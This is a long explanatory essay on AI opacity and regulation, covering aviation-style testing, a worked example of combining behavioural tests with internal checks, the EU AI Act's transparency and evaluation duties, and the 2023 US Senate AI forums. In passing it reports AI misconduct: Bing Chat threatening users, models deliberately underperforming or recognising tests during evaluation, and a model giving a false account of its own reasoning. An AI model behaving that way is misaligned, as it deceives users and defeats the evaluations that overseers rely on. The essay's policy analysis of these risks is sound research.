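Solving the problem of opacity would make special rules for AI unnecessary only if opacity were the only reason for them, and aviation suggests that it isn't. Engineers understand aircraft far better than anyone understands a language model, yet every certification project includes ground and flight tests, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's page *Airworthiness Certification*.

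The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) explains how a manufacturer can show that an airliner's structure will carry its limit loads, the largest expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation, and its higher ultimate loads without failing. The manufacturer must prove this with structural tests unless its method of analysis is known to be reliable. For complex structures in modern aircraft, the FAA trusts computer models and engineering formulas only when full-scale tests have validated them. If the results differ from the predictions, the manufacturer should find out why, even if nothing broke. The tests therefore check the engineers' understanding as well as the aircraft. Where no reliable method of analysis exists, the manufacturer can rely on tests alone, so regulators can require testing even without a theory that predicts the results.

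Someone who thinks the opacity problem is solved could reply that the FAA lets understanding replace some tests. When a structure is nearly identical to one the manufacturer has already tested, analysis backed by the old results may be enough. More generally, the FAA expects analysis to supply much of the evidence, because proving everything by tests is impractical. If interpretability became as dependable as stress analysis, regulators could let it replace some tests of AI models.

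But aircraft manufacturers had to validate their methods with tests first, and the concession still depends on correctly judging how new a design is. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amended version of an earlier model because it considered the changes minor. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. FAA staff had tested MCAS in flight, so the case is also a reason not to trust tests too much.

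Solving opacity would also leave corporate secrecy in place, and a company that fully understood its model could even have more to hide.

### What a second kind of check adds

A hypothetical example shows what happens if a legislature accepts an interpretability-based check of a model's internals alongside behavioural tests or instead of them. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 new models have a dangerous capability, and that behavioural tests catch 80% of these with no false alarms. The tests clear 920 models, of which 20 are dangerous, so a model that passes still has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous.

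An internal check that catches 50% of dangerous models, and is equally good at catching those the tests missed, would find 10 of the remaining 20. That would leave 10 dangerous models among 910, or 1.1%. If the legislature used the internal check instead of the tests, 50 dangerous models would remain among 950, or 5.3%.

| Checks used | Dangerous models missed | Models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
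|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Tests | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| Internal check | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| Both, independent | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| Both, with the internal check missing everything the tests miss | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |

In general, if p is the share of models that are dangerous and m is the share of those that the checks miss, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

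For two independent checks, m is the product of their separate miss rates, here 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

The two checks may well miss the same models. The internal check could find anywhere from none to all of the 20 dangerous models that the tests missed. A probe trained on dangers that the tests found is likely to be nearer the low end, because it will tend to miss whatever the tests missed. A readout showing that a model has recognised a test could do better, since it may detect what made the test fail. Developers who want credit for an internal check should therefore report how many dangerous models it catches that the tests missed, as well as its overall detection rate.

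The least certain number in the example is the 10% initial chance of danger, since new capabilities are hard to predict. A clean test result divides the odds of danger by five whatever the initial chance, so people who disagree about that chance can still agree to run the tests. But the chance of danger that remains after a clean result still depends on the initial one. It is about 0.2% if the initial chance was 1%, and about 17% if it was 50%.

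Real checks also raise false alarms. If the tests wrongly flagged 5% of the 900 safe models, 45 of the 125 alarms would be false. That would be a serious problem under a law that blocked every flagged model, and a much smaller one under a law that required the developer to report the result and investigate. The assumed detection rates are also optimistic, since auditors have missed many of the faults that researchers planted. If an internal check ever caught more than the tests did, it would be the better choice for anyone limited to one.

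### Research first, rules later

Understanding of models is improving, and legislators could reasonably want better science before they write a law, but waiting makes sense only if they will know more afterward.

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about delaying the technology itself. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that society should adopt a technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. Gans (2024) examines the best rate of AI adoption when the harms are uncertain. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, concludes that the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms during it, since otherwise only someone who was very worried would have reason to stop. Postponing a law is different from pausing AI, because companies keep releasing models in the meantime, but legislators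 still have to ask who will collect the evidence while they wait.

Companies often have reasons not to document problems with their AI models. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, as Casper and colleagues point out. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If nobody has a duty to test and report, delaying legislation to gather evidence may therefore produce less evidence than its supporters expect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, says that policymakers can greatly help research by getting frontier developers to report more. A legislature could fund research and require reports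 in the same year.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a formal model in which a tax on expected harm does not give the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes. The best policy in the model has two stages. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial, and then uses the trial's results to release or withdraw it. This is close to a testing mandate with a power to block release. It works only if the trial reduces uncertainty about the harm, and people who call the science too young would dispute that it does.

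The best argument for waiting is that unclear legal duties can do harm. Gans cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. That finding concerned liability rather than testing, but a vague duty to make a model "safe" could have a similar effect. However, waiting also has a drawback. Major laws usually take years to write and put into effect, while the best models improve from month to month, so a legislature that starts only when the science has settled will not have a law until some years later.

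### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who had to prove their case. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* expresses this through hypothesis testing, a statistical method in which the auditor keeps a starting assumption, the null hypothesis, unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Let g(f) measure how far a model f exceeds a legal limit, so that a model complies when g(f) is zero or less. The law can presume either of two things:

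Compliance: g(f) ≤ 0

Non-compliance: g(f) > 0

If the law presumes that a company complies, the auditor has to prove a violation, and the company has an incentive to disclose as little as possible. Presuming non-compliance instead requires the company to supply enough evidence to overturn that assumption. New York City's hiring law requires "statistically significant" audits but doesn't say which presumption applies. This gap is serious because a significance test can reject the starting assumption but can't confirm it, so an auditor who presumes compliance could never get a significant result in favour of an entirely fair system, however long they tested it.

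The amount of testing a company needs can depend heavily on whether the law presumes compliance. Suppose the law allows at most one dangerous answer per 1,000. If it presumes compliance, a company needs no test results to be treated as compliant. If it presumes non-compliance, the company needs about 3,000 safe answers in a row to meet the usual 5% standard of significance, and the test questions have to resemble real use.

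European law already reverses the burden of proof in some cases. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, says that consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. When authorities act under the precautionary principle, they may require the producer to prove the absence of danger, but only case by case, not for all products. They must first identify a possible harm, evaluate the scientific data and establish how uncertain the science is. Any measure must be proportionate, take account of the costs and benefits of acting or not acting, and remain open to review as the science develops. The opacity of AI models adds to the uncertainty, but authorities must still identify a possible harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a weaker reading of the principle, on which it justifies restrictive rules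 but does not require them, so a legislature that declines to act has not breached it.

A strict demand to prove the absence of danger would amount to a ban on frontier models, since no developer can meet it. More workable proposals ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence, or for proof that a model meets a stated standard. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) shows mathematically that regulators can design schemes of this kind that fully achieve their aim for some rules but not for others. According to the paper, such proposals share the reasoning that providers know more about their models than regulators do, and so should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance. This reasoning works well when companies keep information secret, but less well when a model's inner workings are poorly understood, because the developer may then know little more than the regulator.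 In that case, the better reason to put the burden on the developer is that it chose to build the model and expects to profit from it.

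## How did opacity shape the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act began with a concern about how to prove that an AI system had broken the law. In 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published a White Paper, which sets out ideas before there is a bill. The Commission pointed out that EU law already banned discrimination and made manufacturers liable for defective products, with or without AI. But someone who suspected an AI system of breaking these laws might be unable to prove it. The Commission attributed this to several features of AI, the first of which was opacity, or the "black box-effect".

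Worry about opacity led to duties for companies that sell or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT, and the reasons they gave were more about what these models might be able to do than about how they work inside.

### Opacity as a problem of evidence

One of the White Paper's examples was a self-driving car. Under EU product liability law, an injured person has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused them damage. This is difficult if nobody can trace why the car's software misread an object on the road. Authorities have the same difficulty when checking whether a company has obeyed the law. The Commission asked for views on adapting the burden of proof in national liability rules.

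The White Paper also suggested that developers of high-risk systems keep records of the data they used for training and testing, descriptions of their methods and sometimes the data themselves. The Commission expected people to be able to use these records to trace and verify questionable decisions, which was too optimistic for neural networks. Records can reveal that a company trained its hiring software almost entirely on men's CVs, but, as the fully documented Olmo models show, they don't explain how the weights produce a particular output. The White Paper calls the behaviour of AI products "largely defined and constrained by its developers", which fits badly with OpenAI's later description of training.

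National governments used similar terms in Council conclusions from October 2020, which called for action on opacity, complexity, bias and "a certain degree of unpredictability". The aim was again to protect fundamental rights and make existing rules easier to enforce. The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2021 proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, cites these conclusions.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which studied the problems and options behind the proposal, listed five characteristics of AI that cause problems: opacity, complexity, continuous adaptation and unpredictability, autonomous behaviour, and dependence on data. It defined opacity as the limited ability of the human mind to understand how certain AI systems operate. Citing an OECD report, it explained that neural networks find data correlations too complex for people to follow.

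These definitions are imprecise, and two of them overlap. The Commission used "black box" for the limited ability of even the most advanced experts to "monitor" a system, although people can monitor the outputs of a system they don't understand. It gave nearly the same explanation for why opacity and complexity are problems. By unpredictability it meant that some systems keep learning in use and may change their behaviour. A different kind of unpredictability mattered in 2023, because the weights of a large language model normally stay fixed after release and its unexpected abilities come from training.

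In the impact assessment, the Commission goes on to argue that these characteristics create risks to safety and rights and make enforcement harder, which in turn causes legal uncertainty, public mistrust and a patchwork of national laws. It also made an economic case for regulating AI on this basis, citing a European Parliament study which estimated that a common EU framework on AI ethics could bring €294.9 billion in additional GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. A ten-year forecast of the effects of AI policy can't be accurate to the nearest €100 million, but the Commission's use of the estimate shows that it was citing competitiveness in support of the law before competitiveness became the main argument against parts of it.

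### What high-risk systems must explain

The Act treats a system as high-risk if it falls into one of two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and courts. Annex I covers products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

Opacity is part of the reason some AI systems are classified as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts systems that help judges interpret facts and law in this group because of the risks of "potential biases, errors and opacity" (recital 61). On police use, it warns that a person's right to a fair trial and a defence could suffer where AI systems are not "sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented" (recital 59). A suspect may be unable to get meaningful information about a system or challenge its results in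 court, even when the company that built the system fully understands it.

The Act's general statement on opacity is in recital 72, which calls for transparency before a high-risk system goes on the market, to address "concerns related to opacity and complexity". Providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed, should design them so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can understand how they work, evaluate their functionality and comprehend their strengths and limitations. The equivalent recital in the 2021 proposal described the problem more bluntly, as opacity that can make some systems incomprehensible to people or too complex for them, but it called for only a certain degree of transparency.

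The binding duty is in Article 13, and it is weaker than recital 72. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the official consolidated text, a system's operation must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that may affect that accuracy and the known risks. The instructions must also describe the system's technical means of providing information relevant to explaining its output, and give deployers information that helps them interpret the output, but both requirements apply only "where applicable".

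The European Parliament had wanted stricter requirements. According to a summary by the British-Polish business association BPCC during the negotiations, Parliament's version required providers to use all available technical means to make the output interpretable to themselves and to users. Users were also supposed to understand the system well enough to explain its decisions to the people affected. Every advance in interpretability would have raised this legal standard by adding to the available means. The final article is much closer to the Commission's original proposal, though under recital 64 providers should still take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art.

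The meaning of "interpret" determines how much Article 13 requires of a system that nobody can fully explain. Suppose a bank buys a neural network that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and the provider states in the instructions that, in tests, 8% of applicants who scored about 70 later failed to repay. The bank can then interpret a score of 70 in the sense of knowing what it stands for, and the provider can supply that information from tests alone. But if interpreting a score means knowing why a particular applicant got 70 rather than 80, the provider of a large neural network probably can't comply, or can do so only with techniques that may be misleading.

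The weaker reading fits the article better. If every system had to be able to explain its outputs, there would be little point in requiring a description of how it does so only "where applicable". In support of the stronger reading, the general duty in the article's first paragraph has no such exception, and recital 72 mentions understanding how the system works. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, connects explainability techniques with both the general duty and the specific items, so a cautious provider may use them whichever reading is right.

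| Provision | What it requires | Does anyone have to understand the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, general duty | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | No, if interpreting means knowing what an output stands for; yes, if it means knowing the reasons for it |
| Article 13, accuracy | The accuracy found in tests and the circumstances that may change it | No |
| Article 13, explanation | A description of any technical means of explaining the output | Only as far as the system has such means |
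| Recital 71, records | Documentation of data, training and testing, and automatic logs | No |
| Recital 73, biometric matches | At least two people separately confirm certain matches before anyone acts on them | No |
| Article 86 | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | Not for the role; sometimes for the main elements |

The rule on biometric matches is an example of a safeguard that can work despite opacity. Two officers can compare a face with a photograph and reject a wrong match without knowing how the software chose the photograph. This check doesn't work for a prediction that somebody will commit a crime or default on a loan, because there is nothing to compare it with yet.

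For most high-risk AI systems, nobody outside the company has to check the provider's account before sale. In recital 125, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that the complexity of these systems makes outside assessment important, but they limit it, at least at first, because of the current experience of professional product certifiers and the different nature of the risks. Providers assess their own systems, except for biometric systems and products that already need certification. This is a version of the "too early to test" argument, but the legislators still required an assessment. Busuioc and colleagues' objection to the draft law still largely applies, because the company that wants to sell an opaque system also writes the explanation of it.

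### A right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people affected by certain AI-based decisions a right to an explanation. The Commission's proposal did not include this right; Parliament added it in 2023. The European consumer organisation BEUC claims credit for the idea in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which complains of decisions by "obscure algorithms" that consumers can't understand or challenge. An article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc notes that the right entered the Act "relatively quietly", while people were arguing about prohibited uses and generative AI.

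*Article 86* of the AI Act gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure and allows exceptions under other laws.

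The deployer has to give the explanation, although it usually knows less about the model than the provider does. In the loan example, the bank could explain the system's role by accurately saying that the network scored the application, that the bank refuses anyone below 60 and that an employee reviewed the file. To identify the main elements of the decision, it could run the application again with one fact changed, without looking inside the network. If removing a missed payment from the record raises the score from 55 to 75, the bank can truthfully say that the missed payment made the difference. This method is less reliable when several facts matter only in combination.

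The bank should not rely only on a chatbot's own explanation of why it recommended a refusal. That explanation could be as false as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added two numbers, and the applicant would have no way to tell.

Article 86 would have been more useful in the Dutch childcare benefits case, where the obstacle was a lack of access to information. Systems that decide whether someone is entitled to public benefits are now high-risk under the Act, and an authority that can't explain what role its system played in a decision would breach Article 86.

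### The 2023 dispute over foundation models

The 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its uses and had no rules for models that people could use for almost anything. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew attention to this gap. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. According to the letter, companies were racing to build digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control".

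Parliament's position of June 2023 went further than the final law on this point. Its Article 28b would have required providers of foundation models to achieve appropriate levels of "performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" (corrigibility roughly means that people can correct or stop a model). Providers would have had to assess these through extensive testing, documented analysis and evaluations involving independent experts.

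The interpretability requirement would probably have been very hard to enforce, because researchers could explain so little about how models worked. A strict regulator could have concluded that no large model was interpretable enough to sell, while a lenient one could have accepted almost any effort. The testing requirements were more practical because companies already knew how to run tests, even if they couldn't say what a good result proved.

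More than 150 executives of European companies, including Siemens and Renault, replied with their own open letter at the end of June. They mainly objected that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. They also wrote that because so little was known about the real risks and uses of generative AI, the law should state only broad principles and leave the details to an expert body. The people who had called for a pause had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lack of knowledge.

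The negotiators then looked for a compromise. Parliament, the Council and the Commission met on 24 October and seemed close to agreeing on stricter duties for only the most powerful models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's note *AI Act at risk* (2023). Parliament gave up its plan for rules covering every foundation model. Spain, which was chairing the Council, circulated a draft along these lines on 5 November.

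Germany, France and Italy objected, and on 18 November they circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead of statutory rules for foundation models, according to the news service Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Under their plan, there would be no sanctions at first (Euractiv, 2023). Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the three governments called the plan "mandatory self-regulation" and contrasted it with what they called untested norms.

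The three governments' main argument of principle was that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", as TechInformed quoted it. Someone could believe this about a model whose workings were a complete mystery, so it is not a claim that researchers understand the models. The governments also complained of uncertainty, but about the proposed rules, whose effects were untested, rather than about the models.

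The argument works fairly well for software that ranks CVs, which is harmless until an employer relies on it, but less well for general-purpose models. Whether a model can help a novice make a weapon depends largely on how the developer trained it, and a small company that builds a product on the model would struggle to find out.

The three governments partly conceded this by proposing model cards. Developers would have to publish a card describing each model's functioning, capabilities and limits, according to National Technology News' *France, Germany and Italy agree on foundations for AI regulation*. A developer could not describe a large model's functioning in any detail beyond its architecture, and could describe its capabilities and limits only after testing for them. An accurate model card would therefore have required many of the same evaluations as a statute. The main disagreement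 was over whether the law should spell out the duties and punish companies that ignored them.

Competitiveness probably mattered more to the three governments than any view about how models work. GZERO Media interpreted their agreement as a wish to bolster European AI. But competitiveness was a weaker objection to the October compromise than to Parliament's June text because, as Taylor Wessing pointed out, the stricter duties would mostly fall on leading providers, and most of those were not European. The objection makes more sense if the three governments expected European companies to join the leaders.

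### What the December deal requires

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It kept binding rules but gave codes of practice a large part in carrying them out. All providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

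Under recital 114, providers have to perform the necessary evaluations, in particular before a model first goes on the market. These include adversarial testing, in which the company's own staff or independent outsiders deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Interpretability, which the European Parliament had wanted in June, is no longer on the list. In recitals 110 to 115, Parliament and the Council explain systemic risk and the duties that follow from it. They refer to weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other possible harms, but not to opacity.

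The EU AI Act comes closest to stating what people know about AI models in recital 111, which says that a model's full range of capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market". This unpredictability creates a practical difficulty, because the law is supposed to apply extra duties to the most capable models before their release, when nobody fully knows how capable they are.

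The legislators' solution was to count computation. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of the kind that make up a neural network. (California's SB 1047 would also use a compute threshold.) A provider can work out this number from its plans before training ends. For language models, engineers often use the approximation

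C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes about two operations to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with about 49 billion parameters per token and 33 trillion training tokens, that gives

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24

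which is 3% below the threshold. The approximation leaves out some of the work of processing long texts, and recital 111 also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The true total could easily be above 10^25.

A model more capable than any available in 2023 can fall exactly at the computation threshold legislators set that year, because developers have learned to get more capability from each operation. The legislators expected this. In the same recital, they call computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and ask for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its training data, number of users, autonomy and the tools it can use.

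The law also presumes that a model meeting the threshold poses systemic risk, and the provider has to rebut that presumption. The provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, and may then try to show that the model is an exception because of its specific characteristics. In principle, a company could use evidence about a model's internals to support that case, though such evidence can't yet show that a model has no hidden faults.

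The duty to evaluate is mostly what Casper and colleagues call a process rule. It requires companies to look for dangers and deal with them, but once it applies, it doesn't depend on passing a particular test or set a numerical limit. A company can comply without being able to explain how its model works, and it would still have to run the evaluations even if researchers could one day explain the model completely.

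The Act's rules on open models distinguish between kinds of transparency more clearly than most of the debate did. According to recitals 102 and 104, a provider that openly releases a model's weights and publishes information on its architecture and use counts as highly transparent and can skip some of the documentation. The provider must still summarise the training content, because an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal the training data. Publishing the weights also doesn't exempt the provider from the extra duties for models that pose a systemic risk.

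### The 2025 Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to carry out an evaluation. Recital 117 makes codes of practice a central tool for compliance, though providers that don't follow one can show by other adequate means that they meet their obligations. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025.

The code's chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk. Signatories promise evaluations that are at least state of the art, with methods such as question sets, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and studies of how much more people can do with the model's help. They also promise open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Because a model may underperform on purpose, the code calls for evaluators to reduce the risk of being deceived. It also calls for independent external evaluators, with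 some exceptions.

The code doesn't require signatories to explain their models' internal computations. Among emerging safety measures, it mentions ways of making a model's written chain of reasoning transparent, but this falls short of interpretability because the written reasoning is itself an output. The code is realistic in that it calls for tests that companies could already carry out in 2025 and leaves room for better methods.

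### Why the EU delayed its own rules

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk duties had started to apply, the European Commission proposed to amend the Act. It gave practical reasons. Member states had been slow to appoint authorities and assessment bodies, and there were no harmonised standards, guidance or compliance tools for the high-risk requirements. The Commission feared that these delays would raise costs and slow innovation. It did not argue that progress in interpretability had weakened the case for the duties, though the proposal would have been a natural place to do so.

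The European Commission proposed tying the starting date for the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support, as its list of the measures shows. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's vote on 16 June 2026, and the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July.

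The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives reasons for the change similar to those in the proposal. Delays in standards and national arrangements had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected", and companies and others had asked for clarification. The stated aim was to help them without reducing protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. These reasons concern cost, standards and timing, and don't depend on whether anyone has learned more about the inner workings of models since 2021.

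Opacity may still have indirectly helped to delay the rules by slowing work on the standards. People writing a standard for Article 13 have to decide what counts as "sufficiently transparent", which is harder for a neural network than for a simple scoring formula. But standards can also be late for ordinary reasons, such as slow committees and disagreements between companies, and the official explanation doesn't single out any technical obstacle.

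The high-risk duties now start 16 months later for the uses in Annex III and 12 months later for the products in Annex I, according to an unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 13 will apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to those products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Courts are therefore unlikely to rule soon on what it means to interpret an output. The consolidated text marks no amendments to the wording of Article 13 or Article 86.

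According to the same guide, the Omnibus kept all the rules already in force, including the duties on general-purpose models that began in August 2025. The Omnibus also added two prohibited practices, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions new enforcement powers for the AI Office. The EU has thus postponed the duties that grew out of its original concern with opacity but kept its later requirement to test the most powerful models.

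## What was the US Senate told about black boxes in 2023?

In June 2023, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York, launched a plan for AI legislation called the SAFE Innovation Framework. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (mainly those of democracy) and explainability, according to the R Street Institute's *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking*. In the launch speech, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer called explainability "perhaps the greatest challenge we face on AI". The European Parliament voted the same month for a similar demand, that foundation models be interpretable.

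Less than six months later, a venture capitalist told a Senate forum in writing that the AI industry had solved the black box problem. The claim was false, as he later admitted. There is little sign that senators believed him, though by then many had become wary of strict regulation for other reasons.

### What Schumer wanted companies to explain

Schumer said that even experts don't always know why algorithms produce the answers they do. He wanted to require companies to develop a way for users to understand, in simple terms, why an AI system gave a particular answer and where the answer came from.

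A company could meet half of this demand without understanding its model. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a medicine is safe during pregnancy. If the chatbot searched the web first, it can link to the page it found. But the link doesn't show whether the model relied on that page, or why it relied on it rather than one that disagreed. Finding that out takes interpretability, and in 2023 nobody could do it for a large model.

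Schumer said that explainability should be Congress's top priority but that the private sector had to take the lead on it, according to WilmerHale's *Congress and the White House Announce Framework, Working Group and Plans* (2023), a law firm's summary. Under this plan, Congress would be requiring something that companies had yet to invent, so an industry claim to have invented it would matter a great deal.

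By late November, Schumer was asking for less explainability. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that explainability was at its core about transparency, and that users "should be able to know where that answer came from". He still called explainability a top priority but no longer mentioned why the system chose one answer over another. He also warned that forcing companies to reveal unnecessary amounts of their intellectual property could stifle innovation and help America's adversaries.

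### Closed meetings with published statements

Schumer made these remarks at one of the AI Insight Forums, which he ran with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and Democrat Martin Heinrich. The four senators called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They held three briefings in the summer of 2023 and nine forums in the autumn, with more than 150 experts in all.

The forums were held in private, so the public can read participants' written submissions but not their replies to one another. Ordinary hearings are documented more fully. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), for example, contains the computer scientist Stuart Russell's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July. Russell also took part in the forum at which the "solved" claim appeared, but anything he said about it there is not on record.

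Mike Capps, who attended the seventh forum, told WRAL TechWire, a North Carolina news site, that he hoped to influence the "80 or so staffers" in the room because they would write any legislation.

### Transparent models and secret ones

The seventh forum, on 29 November, covered transparency, explainability and copyright. Capps runs Howso, a company that sells an alternative to neural networks. In his statement to the U.S. Senate, he agreed with Schumer that explainability was the greatest challenge in AI, and wrote that even neural networks with only a few neurons can be virtually impossible to understand. That was too strong even in 2023, because researchers had already explained some behaviours of small networks, but it fairly described large ones.

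Capps recommended a method called instance-based learning, which keeps the original data and answers each question by looking up similar cases. Suppose a bank is deciding whether to lend to Jane Doe. The software finds the ten past applicants most like her. If the bank approved all ten, it can approve her and point to their records as the reason. If it approved six and refused four, the software can flag the case as uncertain.

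In a simple version of the method, the difference between two applicants x and z is

d(x, z) = √(w_1(x_1 − z_1)² + w_2(x_2 − z_2)² + ...)

where x_1 and z_1 might be their incomes, x_2 and z_2 their debts, and so on. The weights w set how much each fact counts. The prediction is the share of the nearest ten whom the bank approved.

This is much easier to follow than a calculation with billions of weights, but the explanation is only as good as the measure of similarity. If postcode has a large weight, the ten most similar applicants may just be Jane Doe's neighbours. The method can also copy past discrimination, because it bases its predictions on the bank's past decisions. Capps answered that people can inspect the data, see which facts mattered and correct the mistakes. They have a better chance of doing so with this method than with a neural network.

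Capps wanted transparency for decisions about parole, medical treatment, college admissions and credit, but thought a black box was probably good enough for a customer service chatbot. His proposal had little to do with frontier models. The law already required some transparency for credit. In September 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders' duty to notify people of adverse decisions applies whatever technology they use, even if they don't understand their models well enough to comply. Under a rule like that, a lender that can't give a reason for a decision because its model is opaque has to find another model.

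Capps had a commercial interest in persuading senators that explainable AI was "available today". But he said explicitly that neural networks were still opaque, and that the way to get transparency was to use something other than neural networks. A week later, senators would read almost the opposite.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also opposed black boxes, though she had no such product to sell. According to WRAL TechWire, she called for government-sponsored certification of companies with access to biometric data, and for laws requiring anyone who provides information to give its source. She also wanted academics to have access to technology companies' content recommendation algorithms. With that access, researchers could measure a system's effects on teenagers, for instance, even if nobody could explain its internal computations.

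Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, focused his U.S. Senate statement (2023) on outside access to AI systems. He wrote that independent researchers find it virtually impossible to get direct access to the leading ones. He considered it legitimate for companies to worry about their trade secrets, security and users' privacy. He proposed letting researchers get the answer to an approved question without seeing anything else.

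One of the techniques he listed, secure multi-party computation, works on the following principle. Suppose an AI company and a health agency want to add two confidential numbers, 7 and 5. The company splits its 7 into 100 and −93, and the agency splits its 5 into 40 and −35. One computer receives 100 and 40 and gets 140. Another receives −93 and −35 and gets −128. Together the totals make 12, although neither computer ever received the 7 or the 5. (Real systems choose the splits at random.)

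When only two sides each contribute a number, each can still work out the other's from the total. Researchers therefore study large groups and add random noise to the results, a technique called differential privacy. Trask acknowledged that this works less well for platforms with few users. His main example was a study of whether an AI system is linked to mental health problems, which would require combining a company's records with medical data that can't leave the health agency. OpenMined had already worked with LinkedIn, Dailymotion and X on outside access to recommendation systems.

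Trask's proposal deals with corporate secrecy. It could show whether heavy users of a chatbot are more often depressed, but not how the model produced the messages they read. His hope of "perfect transparency around important safety questions" was therefore reasonable only for questions that can be answered with statistics about inputs, outputs and users.

### "Now solved"

The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about risk, including what its title called "doomsday scenarios". The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 outside participants, several of whom knew a great deal about neural networks. Besides Russell, they included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's head of preparedness Aleksander Madry, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced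 AI. The list also includes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, which had published the interpretability study *Towards Monosemanticity* two months before the forum.

Martin Casado attended as a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) noted that supporters of AI safety guidelines often point to the black-box nature of the models. He wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. He didn't say which advances.

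The sentence ends Casado's argument that open-source AI is safe. He compared open source to peer review, arguing that when anyone can read a program's code, thousands or millions of people look for its flaws and fix them quickly, while flaws in a closed system may stay hidden for a long time. He concluded that this scrutiny makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary".

The comparison works for ordinary software because programmers can read the code. If a program sends users' passwords to a stranger, a reader can find the line of code that does it. Anyone can also inspect a neural network's weights once a developer releases them, but many people can look at them without seeing what they do. Casado's reply to this objection was that the industry had solved the black-box problem.

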